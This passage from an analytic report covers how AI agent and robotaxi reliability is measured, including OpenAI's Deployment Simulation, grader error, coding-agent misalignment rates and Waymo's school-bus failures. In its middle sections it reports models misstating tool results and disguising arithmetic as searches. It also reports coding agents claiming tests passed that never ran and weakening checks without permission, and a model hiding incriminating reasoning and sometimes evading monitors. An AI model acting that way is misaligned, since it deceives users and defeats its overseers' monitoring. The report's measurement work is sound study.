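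*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) used a more artificial task, in which the agent follows a hidden chain and can see each link only after inspecting the one before. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of an eight-link chain in 87% of runs. If the risk of failure at each link were constant, it would have reached the end of a 16-link chain in about 75% of runs, but it did so in 13%. The 87% and 13% figures each seem to come from only 15 runs, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Across Mittal's long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

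Success rates can drop steeply as tasks get longer, even for more capable models. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 completed over 90% of the shortest tasks in one domain and under 10% of the longest. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, so these percentages are out of date. Developers still have good reason to measure failures at the task length users will need, instead of estimating the failure rate from short tasks.

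### Repeated attempts at the same task

An agent can also complete a task on Monday and fail at the same task on Tuesday. This matters to anyone who runs the same job every day, and an average success rate conceals it. The all-of-$k$ success rate, usually written pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues used it in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. If the agent completes task $t$ with probability $p_t$ and there are $M$ tasks,

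$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}p_t^{\,k}.$$

Analysts can estimate $p_t^{\,k}$ from $K$ runs with $c$ successes by taking the share of sets of $k$ of those runs in which every run succeeded, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{K}{k}$. For example, if four of five runs succeed, the estimated probability that two runs both succeed is 6/10.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on this measure. In the table below, one agent always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of completing each task.

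| Measure | Same 60% of tasks every time | 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 60% | 60% |
| Success in all of five runs | 60% | 8% |
| Success in at least one of five runs | 60% | 99% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

The steady agent is much easier to use safely, because its owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same idea to deliberate attacks. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of an attacker's $n$ attempts. The attacker can learn from each refusal, so raising the single-attempt pass rate to the power $n$ could overestimate the model's safety.

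Outcome consistency, the last row of the table, comes from the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each model five times on every task in two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and handles files. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, where they used only 26 of the 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. The formula is

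$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}(2\hat p_t-1)^2,$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task $t$. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. An agent that failed at everything would therefore get a perfect score. Five runs also make an erratic agent look a little steadier than it is. One that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because chance alone often produces a lopsided result.

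Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models, and the smaller models were often at least as consistent as the larger ones. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to disruption, and the match between an agent's stated confidence and its results. Across models released over 24 months, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved substantially.

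The score is flat partly because most models already coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, two of the three robustness tests, which left little room for improvement on them. This does not explain the low consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a separate measure because a capable agent is sure to be reliable only when its accuracy is nearly perfect. The formula for outcome consistency supports this. An agent with 95% accuracy must have a true outcome consistency of at least 0.81, but one with 60% accuracy can have anything from 0.04 to 1.

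They set a hard constraint that safety must not get worse, so that an average can't hide a decline. But the benchmarks are too small to measure rare breaches of safety rules. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs, and a breach that happens once in 1,000 runs has a 12% chance of appearing among them.

### Deployment Simulation

Failures that occur a few times in 100,000 replies call for a much larger sample, preferably one that resembles real use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which tests a new model on real conversations that users had with an earlier one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set it out in five steps:

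1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations and keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message. This part is the prefix.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in place of the one the old model gave.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer was not yet tracking.
4. A grader checks the replies for each known kind of failure, and the share that fail becomes the forecast. The developer then freezes the list of failures, the graders' instructions and the forecasts.
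5. After release, the same graders check a sample of the new model's real replies, and the developer compares the two rates.

Real conversations help in estimating failure rates because models can often recognise an artificial test and may behave differently in one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of conventional evaluations.

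The method replaces only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how users would respond to the new model or how an early mistake might grow. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories of failure it tracked, eleven covered disallowed content, such as hateful or extremist material, and nine covered misconduct by the model, mostly forms of dishonesty. The sample excluded business customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. It therefore consists mainly of ordinary chat and includes little of the work that agents do.

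Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind to the outcome. Williams and colleagues registered them publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release, but replaced them on 20 April, after it, because they had made the simulation more realistic. They say that none of them looked at the outcomes until the following day. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made Deployment Simulation look worse.

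### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three releases that had a predecessor in the data, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's older test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it had found no failures by any model and so could not predict a change. Excluding those three cases narrows the simulation's lead to nine against seven out of 10.

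Forecasts of the rates themselves were less successful. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. That is useful accuracy for events this rare, but it is hard to beat the much cruder method of assuming that the new model will fail at the same rate as the last one.

To compare the two, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. For a forecast rate $\hat r$ and an observed rate $q$, the penalty per reply is

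$$-\left[q\log\hat r+(1-q)\log(1-\hat r)\right].$$

For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a lower penalty than the crude rule in 11 of the 20 categories, but the simulation's average penalty was slightly higher. A test of whether the simulation was better gave a $p$-value of 0.66, above the 0.05 threshold for evidence in its favour.

| Failure, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
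|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while presenting the action as a search. The simulation predicted that it would become much rarer with GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Without this category, the simulation and the crude rule would have had nearly equal penalties. The headline result of 12 out of 13 excludes it because the older test covers only disallowed content.

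The simulation's predictions were closer than the crude rule's in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where accuracy matters more, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. A developer cannot know beforehand which categories will change that much, so cannot tell which method to trust for each. A large predicted change is best treated as a reason to investigate before release.

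Williams and colleagues traced the errors by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment, once these were available. If the simulated rate differs from GPT-5.4's real rate, the simulated environment must be at fault, because the model and the conversations are the same. If old and new prefixes give different simulated rates, the way people use the model must have changed. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and with a perfect one the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the environment's errors arose mainly because they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since fixed this.

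Even with a perfect simulation, the failure rate being estimated would change over time. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although changes to the models' standing instructions during that time complicate the comparison.

### The smallest detectable rate

OpenAI says the lowest rate these experiments can measure for a known kind of failure is about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one failure on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none.

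Discovering an unknown kind of failure takes more examples. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in a sample of about 700,000 real replies. A failure with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If at most 10 new kinds of failure occur at or above that rate, the chance that any of them appears fewer than 10 times is at most 5%.

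The audit found no new failures in GPT-5.4's real replies. This is evidence against new failures more common than about three in 100,000, provided the audit never overlooks a failure that appears 10 times. Little evidence supports that assumption. Williams and colleagues showed that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that failure was fairly common and they already knew about it.

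A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling dangerous situations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. This approach is related to extrapolating the tail of a distribution from smaller samples.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll regenerated the last reply in each conversation with five newer OpenAI models and compared the failure rates in 19 categories with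 the rates in real use.

The forecasts were rough, though better than one might expect from such old data. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In a similar comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

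Sheahan and Carroll consider six of their eight misconduct categories most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a job. They report errors in these six about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight, unless a few extreme errors dominate one average and not the other. Larger errors in the agentic categories are still plausible, because about two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and a model has little opportunity to lie about a tool in a short chat that does not call for one.

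Outsiders also lack access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misconduct categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty got about three times worse.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because one reply may involve hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer wants to predict.

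Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools. Using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, they had a judge model pick which of two continuations was real and which was simulated. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when they gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. However, the simulator and the judge were both versions of GPT-5.4, so the judge may miss some of the simulator's errors.

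In a later OpenAI simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions in its system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Other developers simulate the user as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of a customer-service agent for card deliveries, with 250 simulated conversations and 1,000 real ones for each of four deployed versions. Testing 250 conversations can catch common faults before release, but a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has only a 22% chance of appearing in them.

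### Grader error

All these rates count what a grader flagged, which can differ greatly from what the agent did wrong. Like a safety driver, a grader misses some failures and raises some false alarms. Let $r$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of good replies it flags). The rate of flags is then

$$q=sr+f(1-r).$$

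If the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 replies and the grader catches 90% of failures with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it correctly flags 9 replies per 100,000 and wrongly flags about 50. The reported rate is therefore about 59 per 100,000, almost six times the true rate. About 85% of the flags are false, even though the grader judges about 99.9% of all replies correctly. Good replies outnumber bad ones by about 10,000 to one, so even this small false-positive rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

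Solving the equation for $r$ gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat r=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

With the figures above, this correction recovers the true rate of 10 per 100,000. But it works only if the developer knows $f$ very precisely.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.04% | 21 |
| 0.05% | 10 |
| 0.06% | −1 |

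To estimate $f$ with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points, or one reply in 100,000, the developer would need about five million replies already known to be good. Even if $f$ were known exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would make the corrected rate imprecise. A sample of 200,000 replies would yield about 118 flags, and the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 6 per 100,000, more than half the rate itself.

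Checking only the flagged replies takes much less work. If people review all 118 and confirm 18, the confirmed rate is 9 per 100,000, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimated rate of 10 per 100,000. This estimate assumes that the reviewers judge correctly. Sensitivity is still hard to measure, because the two failures that the grader would have missed in this example are among nearly 200,000 unflagged replies.

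Grader error also affects how to interpret the forecasts from Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so they tested whether the simulation could predict the number of flags. If the true rate doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the rate flagged by the grader in the example would rise only 15%, from 59 to 68, and a forecast of no change would look nearly correct.

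Williams and colleagues do not report false-positive rates for their graders, but their results give an upper bound, because a grader's false positives cannot outnumber its total flags. The self-harm grader flagged 3.7 per 100,000 of GPT-5.4's real replies, so its false-positive rate was at most about 0.004%, far below the 0.05% in the example. The bound is much looser for the most common forms of dishonesty, which had more than 200 flags per 100,000 replies. False positives could make up a large part of those flags.

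A correction based on one model may not suit the next, because $s$ and $f$ can both change. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that in adversarial tests it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. If the graders in the 54,000-task simulation relied on the chain of thought, some of Astra's apparent improvement could be due to the graders missing more failures. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so missed failures are unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

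### Rates from real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Claude Opus 5 graded each complete transcript for overselling, such as reporting that tests had passed when the agent never ran them, and for weakening the checks on the agent's work without the user's permission. To reduce false alarms, the researchers had a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe flag before deciding whether to uphold it.

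Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and severe evasion of checks in 1.9%. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. Only cases flagged by the first grader got a second opinion, so the second opinion could not recover severe cases that the first grader had missed. The results also cannot be used to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

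OpenAI found a much lower failure rate when it monitored its own coding agents. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that about 1,000 conversations out of tens of millions triggered moderate-severity alerts over roughly five months, and that many of those 1,000 came from deliberate tests. Even if the total were only 10 million, the rate would be 0.01%, about 190 times lower than the 1.9% for evasion of checks in SWE-chat. OpenAI's agents may have behaved better, but the two counts also used different graders and different definitions of failure, which could by themselves explain much of the gap.

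## How fleet averages hide failures in rare conditions

An agent can have a low overall failure rate and still be dangerous in a rare condition, because the average weights each condition by its share of exposure. A condition that makes up a thousandth of the miles driven barely changes the average unless the agent handles it extremely badly.

### The average as a weighted sum

Divide a fleet's driving into conditions that do not overlap. Let $T_c$ be the miles driven in condition $c$, $N_c$ the failures that happened there and $T$ the total miles. The fleet average is then

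$$\bar\lambda=\frac{\sum_c N_c}{T}=\sum_c\frac{T_c}{T}\times\frac{N_c}{T_c}=\sum_c w_c\lambda_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the condition's share of the miles and $\lambda_c$ is its condition-specific rate.

For the example fleet, which drives 0.1% of its miles in the rare condition, the average is

$$0.999\times1+0.001\times200=1.199,$$

or about 1.2 failures per million miles. If the rare condition were no more dangerous than ordinary driving, the average would be 1.0. Over 10 million miles, that is the difference between 12 expected failures and 10. A Poisson count with a mean of 10 typically varies by about 3 in either direction, so the company could not tell from its total that one condition was 200 times as dangerous as the rest.

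Suppose the company sends the same cars to a city where the rare condition makes up 5% of the miles. The average there is $0.95\times1+0.05\times200$, or about 11 failures per million miles. The fleet's failure rate has risen ninefold, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Because no term in the sum can be negative, the average does put a ceiling on each condition-specific rate:

$$\lambda_c\le\frac{\bar\lambda}{w_c}.$$

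A fleet's average failure rate puts only a loose upper limit on its failure rate in a rare condition. If a fleet averages 1.2 failures per million miles and a condition accounts for a thousandth of its miles, the rate in that condition could be as high as 1,200 failures per million miles.

Averages can also hide a change for the worse. Suppose a software update reduces the failure rate in ordinary conditions by 20%, to 0.8 per million miles, but doubles the rate in the rare condition to 400. The fleet average stays at 1.2. In the city with 5% rare miles, the average rises from about 11 to about 21.

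### When the better agent has the worse average

Comparing two agents' average failure rates can make the more reliable agent look worse, even when both averages are exact. For example, agent B could fail 20% less often than agent A in both easy and hard conditions but still have a higher average failure rate if half of B's miles are in hard conditions and a much smaller share of A's are.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
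|---|---|---|
| Failures per million easy miles | 1 | 0.8 |
| Failures per million hard miles | 10 | 8 |
| Share of hard miles | 10% | 50% |
| Average failures per million miles | 1.9 | 4.4 |

B's average makes it look more than twice as dangerous as A. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it happens here because the two agents drove in different mixes of conditions. With the same mix, B would have the lower average. If both drove 10% hard miles, A would average 1.9 and B about 1.5, and if both drove 50%, A would average 5.5 and B 4.4.

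We can split the gap of 2.5 between the two averages into a part due to the mix of conditions and a part due to the agents. Moving A from its own mix to B's would raise its average by 3.6, from 1.9 to 5.5. Replacing A with B on those roads would then lower the average by 1.1, to 4.4. Methods for predicting a rate under a new mix of conditions use the same arithmetic.

A buyer choosing an agent for a particular city should normally prefer B, whatever the city's share of hard miles. This doesn't apply when an agent chooses its own conditions. If B drives more hard miles because its route planner keeps picking narrow streets that A would avoid, its mix of easy and hard miles is part of its behaviour, and correcting for that mix would hide a fault.

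Comparing road tests in California could easily lead to this mistake, since some companies test on harder roads than others. The published reports do not give mileage for each type of road, so nobody can tell whether the comparison between companies reverses once road type is taken into account.

### The insurance institute's study of Waymo

Driverless cars and people drive in different conditions, so comparisons between them raise the same problem. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives the full results of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study comparing Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Between July 2021 and December 2024, the cars covered about 50 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat.

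The researchers spent most of their effort making the crashes comparable. They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents and then to 736 relevant crashes. Two of the three researchers had to agree on whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and all three discussed any disagreements. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both, which makes the driverless cars look slightly worse. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these 159 crashes.

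This filter is subjective, but the researchers checked it against signs of police involvement in the records. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had marked yes, 42% of those marked maybe and 16% of those marked no.

The human crash rate was based on police-reported crashes and government mileage estimates from the same urban areas. It excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not then operate. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

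| Area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

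The Austin result is too uncertain to count against Waymo. Waymo had two crashes there, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. Even if Waymo's true rate in Austin were the same as in the other three cities, it would have had two or more crashes there about 15% of the time.

Austin is more useful for showing how little a small share of the miles can affect the total. If Waymo had crashed ten times there, about five times the human rate, its overall crash rate would still have been about 65% below the human rate.

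The different mix of cities has little effect on the comparison. Phoenix accounted for 56% of Waymo's miles but only 43% of the human miles. Reweighting the human average to match Waymo's mix lowers it from 4.06 to 3.84, which reduces Waymo's advantage from 68% to 67%. This adjustment doesn't correct for differences between streets or times of day within a city.

Some types of crash were too rare to compare. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate per mile 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times the human rate. The overall reduction of 68% could therefore hide either a serious problem around bicycles or a large improvement.

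### Darkness

Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 26 (41%) happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. These shares don't establish that Waymo's cars have trouble at night, because Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by lighting condition with which to calculate crash rates.

If $d$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven in the dark, the crash rate in the dark relative to the rate in daylight is

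$$\frac{26/d}{38/(1-d)}.$$

If a quarter of the miles were driven in the dark, the cars crashed about twice as often per mile in the dark as in daylight. If half were, they crashed about a third less often in the dark. A taxi service that takes people home from bars could plausibly drive a large share of its miles at night, so we can't tell from the crash counts which estimate is closer to the truth.

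Waymo's human benchmark has the same problem. The company adjusts it for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do more of their driving then than human drivers do, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage. Correcting the benchmark would still not show whether the software has a particular weakness in the dark.

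The evidence on rain is thinner still, since only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads.

### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo's published figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. They had nine injury crashes with cyclists, 86% fewer than the expected 65, so the possible bicycle problem in the smaller data set has not appeared in the larger one. In Austin, where Waymo had driven 38 times as far by June 2026 as in the institute's study, injury crashes were 84% less frequent.

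Injury crashes also give a way to compare the two studies' human benchmarks.

| Area | Human rate in the institute's study, 2021–2024 | Waymo's human benchmark | Waymo's own rate to June 2026 | Reduction by Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
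| Atlanta | not covered | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |

All the rates are injury crashes per million miles. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, which multiplies the recorded rate by about 1.5. That correction explains nearly all the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but it would raise the institute's San Francisco rate to only about 1.9, far below Waymo's 6.7.

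Geography probably explains most of the remaining difference. The institute's benchmark covers the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most. A human average over the wider area includes a lot of easier driving. Waymo's method therefore seems fairer in principle, and the institute's figure of 35% probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. Still, Waymo's benchmark favours Waymo, and the company's overall estimate depends heavily on it. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and nearly 60% of that reduction comes from San Francisco.

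The comparison has other weaknesses. Arizona's threshold for reporting property damage was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which may inflate the human rate in Phoenix. The human rates also include drunk and distracted drivers. Including them is reasonable for judging whether Waymo improves on present traffic, but it makes the human rate easier to beat than that of sober, attentive drivers. And 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt.

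Waymo's cars probably still crash less often than human drivers do, since the gap is large and studies using quite different methods have also found it. But Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than people does not by itself make a fleet safe, and that their result may not hold in new cities or for other companies.

### Stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. American drivers must wait while such a bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Stopped school buses are a rare condition for a taxi, and the failures barely affected Waymo's published safety figures because none of the cars hit anyone.

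In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the car predicted what other road users would do. The software already had a feature meant to stop the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly detect that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

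Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. The company received 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, so the 12 citations amount to less than one per million miles. That rate is reassuring only because the vehicles encountered no stopped school bus on nearly all of those miles.

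The Austin school district counted more illegal passes than Waymo had citations. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district listed 19 since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that its updates were in place, though some of those cars may not yet have received the fix. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the district's count had reached 23 by late January and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May.

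At least one later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, who answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

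A count of how often the cars passed stopped school buses would include this case, while a count limited to the recalled software fault would leave it out. The broader count would be more useful to parents, who have no reason to care whether the error began in the car or in Michigan.

In November 2026, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo cars, into whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the …* (2026) adds, from the agency's filing, that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The total number of incidents is not public.

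This does not show that the fix made no difference. The fault had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards lasted most of a year. Waymo's weekly mileage also nearly doubled between October 2025 and the spring of 2026. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix, and the fleet drove four times as many miles in that period as in the two months before, the rate per mile would have fallen by more than 60%. The later incidents do show that the fix did not solve the whole problem.

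Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires someone to record the car and the police to act on the recording.

### Three denominators for the same failures

Whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers around school buses depends on how we count exposure. School Transportation News' *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* compared violations per vehicle. Austin had recorded 25 violations by a Waymo fleet of just over 100 cars, or about one for every four cars. Among the area's 2.1 million other vehicles, one in 263 had illegally passed a bus. By this measure, Waymo's rate was about 65 times as high.

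That comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day, while a private car may be parked whenever the buses are running. Comparing by mileage is better, though the public data allow only a rough comparison.

Waymo drove about 0.4 million miles a week in Austin in the spring of 2026. At that mileage, 1.5 violations a week would be 3.7 per million miles. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. Over a school year of about 36 weeks, that is about 280 a week. The institute estimates that vehicles travel 9.4 billion miles a year on the area's ordinary roads, or about 180 million a week, so the human rate is about 1.5 violations per million miles.

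| Exposure | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1 in 4 | 1 in 263 | about 65 |
| Miles driven in Austin in school weeks | about 3.7 per million | about 1.5 per million | about 2.5 |
| Stopped school buses met | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The ratio of 2.5 could be too low or too high. Waymo probably drove less in the autumn than in the spring, which would make its true rate higher than estimated. But the human mileage covers a much larger area than the school district, and the outer parts of that area add miles without adding any of the district's buses, which makes the human rate look too low.

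The data for the last row would settle the question, but neither side has published it. Peña told CBS that Waymo's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. He did not give the number for Austin or say whether an encounter includes following a bus that is moving normally. If the Austin cars met 1,000 stopped buses a week, they passed about one in 670 illegally, and if they met 100, they passed one in 67. Waymo may be better than human drivers around school buses, as Peña claims, but nobody outside the company can check this without these figures.

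Knowing the condition also lets the company act on it. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety, accuses the company of putting operations before safety. He treats the matter as one of operational design domain. A car that cannot reliably handle stopped school buses is not fit for the streets and hours in which it will meet them, and the company could withdraw it from those until it can. Waymo's low overall crash rate does not rebut this argument, because it comes almost entirely from other driving.

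Fleet averages can also hide failures in conditions other than school bus encounters, such as flooded roads and freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* covers a recall that came after an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of road on 20 April 2026. In June, Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling software on 3,871 vehicles because a car might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway. Waymo doesn't list either condition separately in its crash statistics, and the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

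### A power cut in San Francisco

The school-bus failures happened one car at a time, but on 20 December 2025 many Waymo cars stopped in the street within a few hours, after a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Some of the cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many sent requests at once that the assistants fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

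A car that reaches a broken traffic light on a normal day quickly gets an answer from a remote assistant, but during a city-wide power cut it may wait for minutes. The chance of failure therefore depended on how many other cars were requesting help, and no number of encounters with isolated broken lights would have revealed that dependence. The condition that mattered was the shortage of remote assistants caused by the power cut, and a larger fleet would have run into it sooner.

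Failures that share a cause also violate the Poisson model, in which the variance equals the mean. Suppose shared causes arise independently at a rate of $\nu$ per year and each one stops $m$ cars. The expected number of stopped cars in a year is $\nu m$, but the variance is $\nu m^2$, so the ratio of variance to mean is $m$ instead of 1. A fleet in which 500 cars a year stall separately therefore has the same average as one in which a single event stalls 500 cars together once a year on average, even though the single event can close a district to ambulances and the separate stalls only inconvenience other drivers.

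Hawkins, in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports safety advocates' objection that blocked junctions and delayed emergency vehicles rarely appear in the crash data that companies have to report. If a stalled car isn't counted as a failure, splitting the mileage into finer conditions will not reveal it.

### Counting failures per encounter

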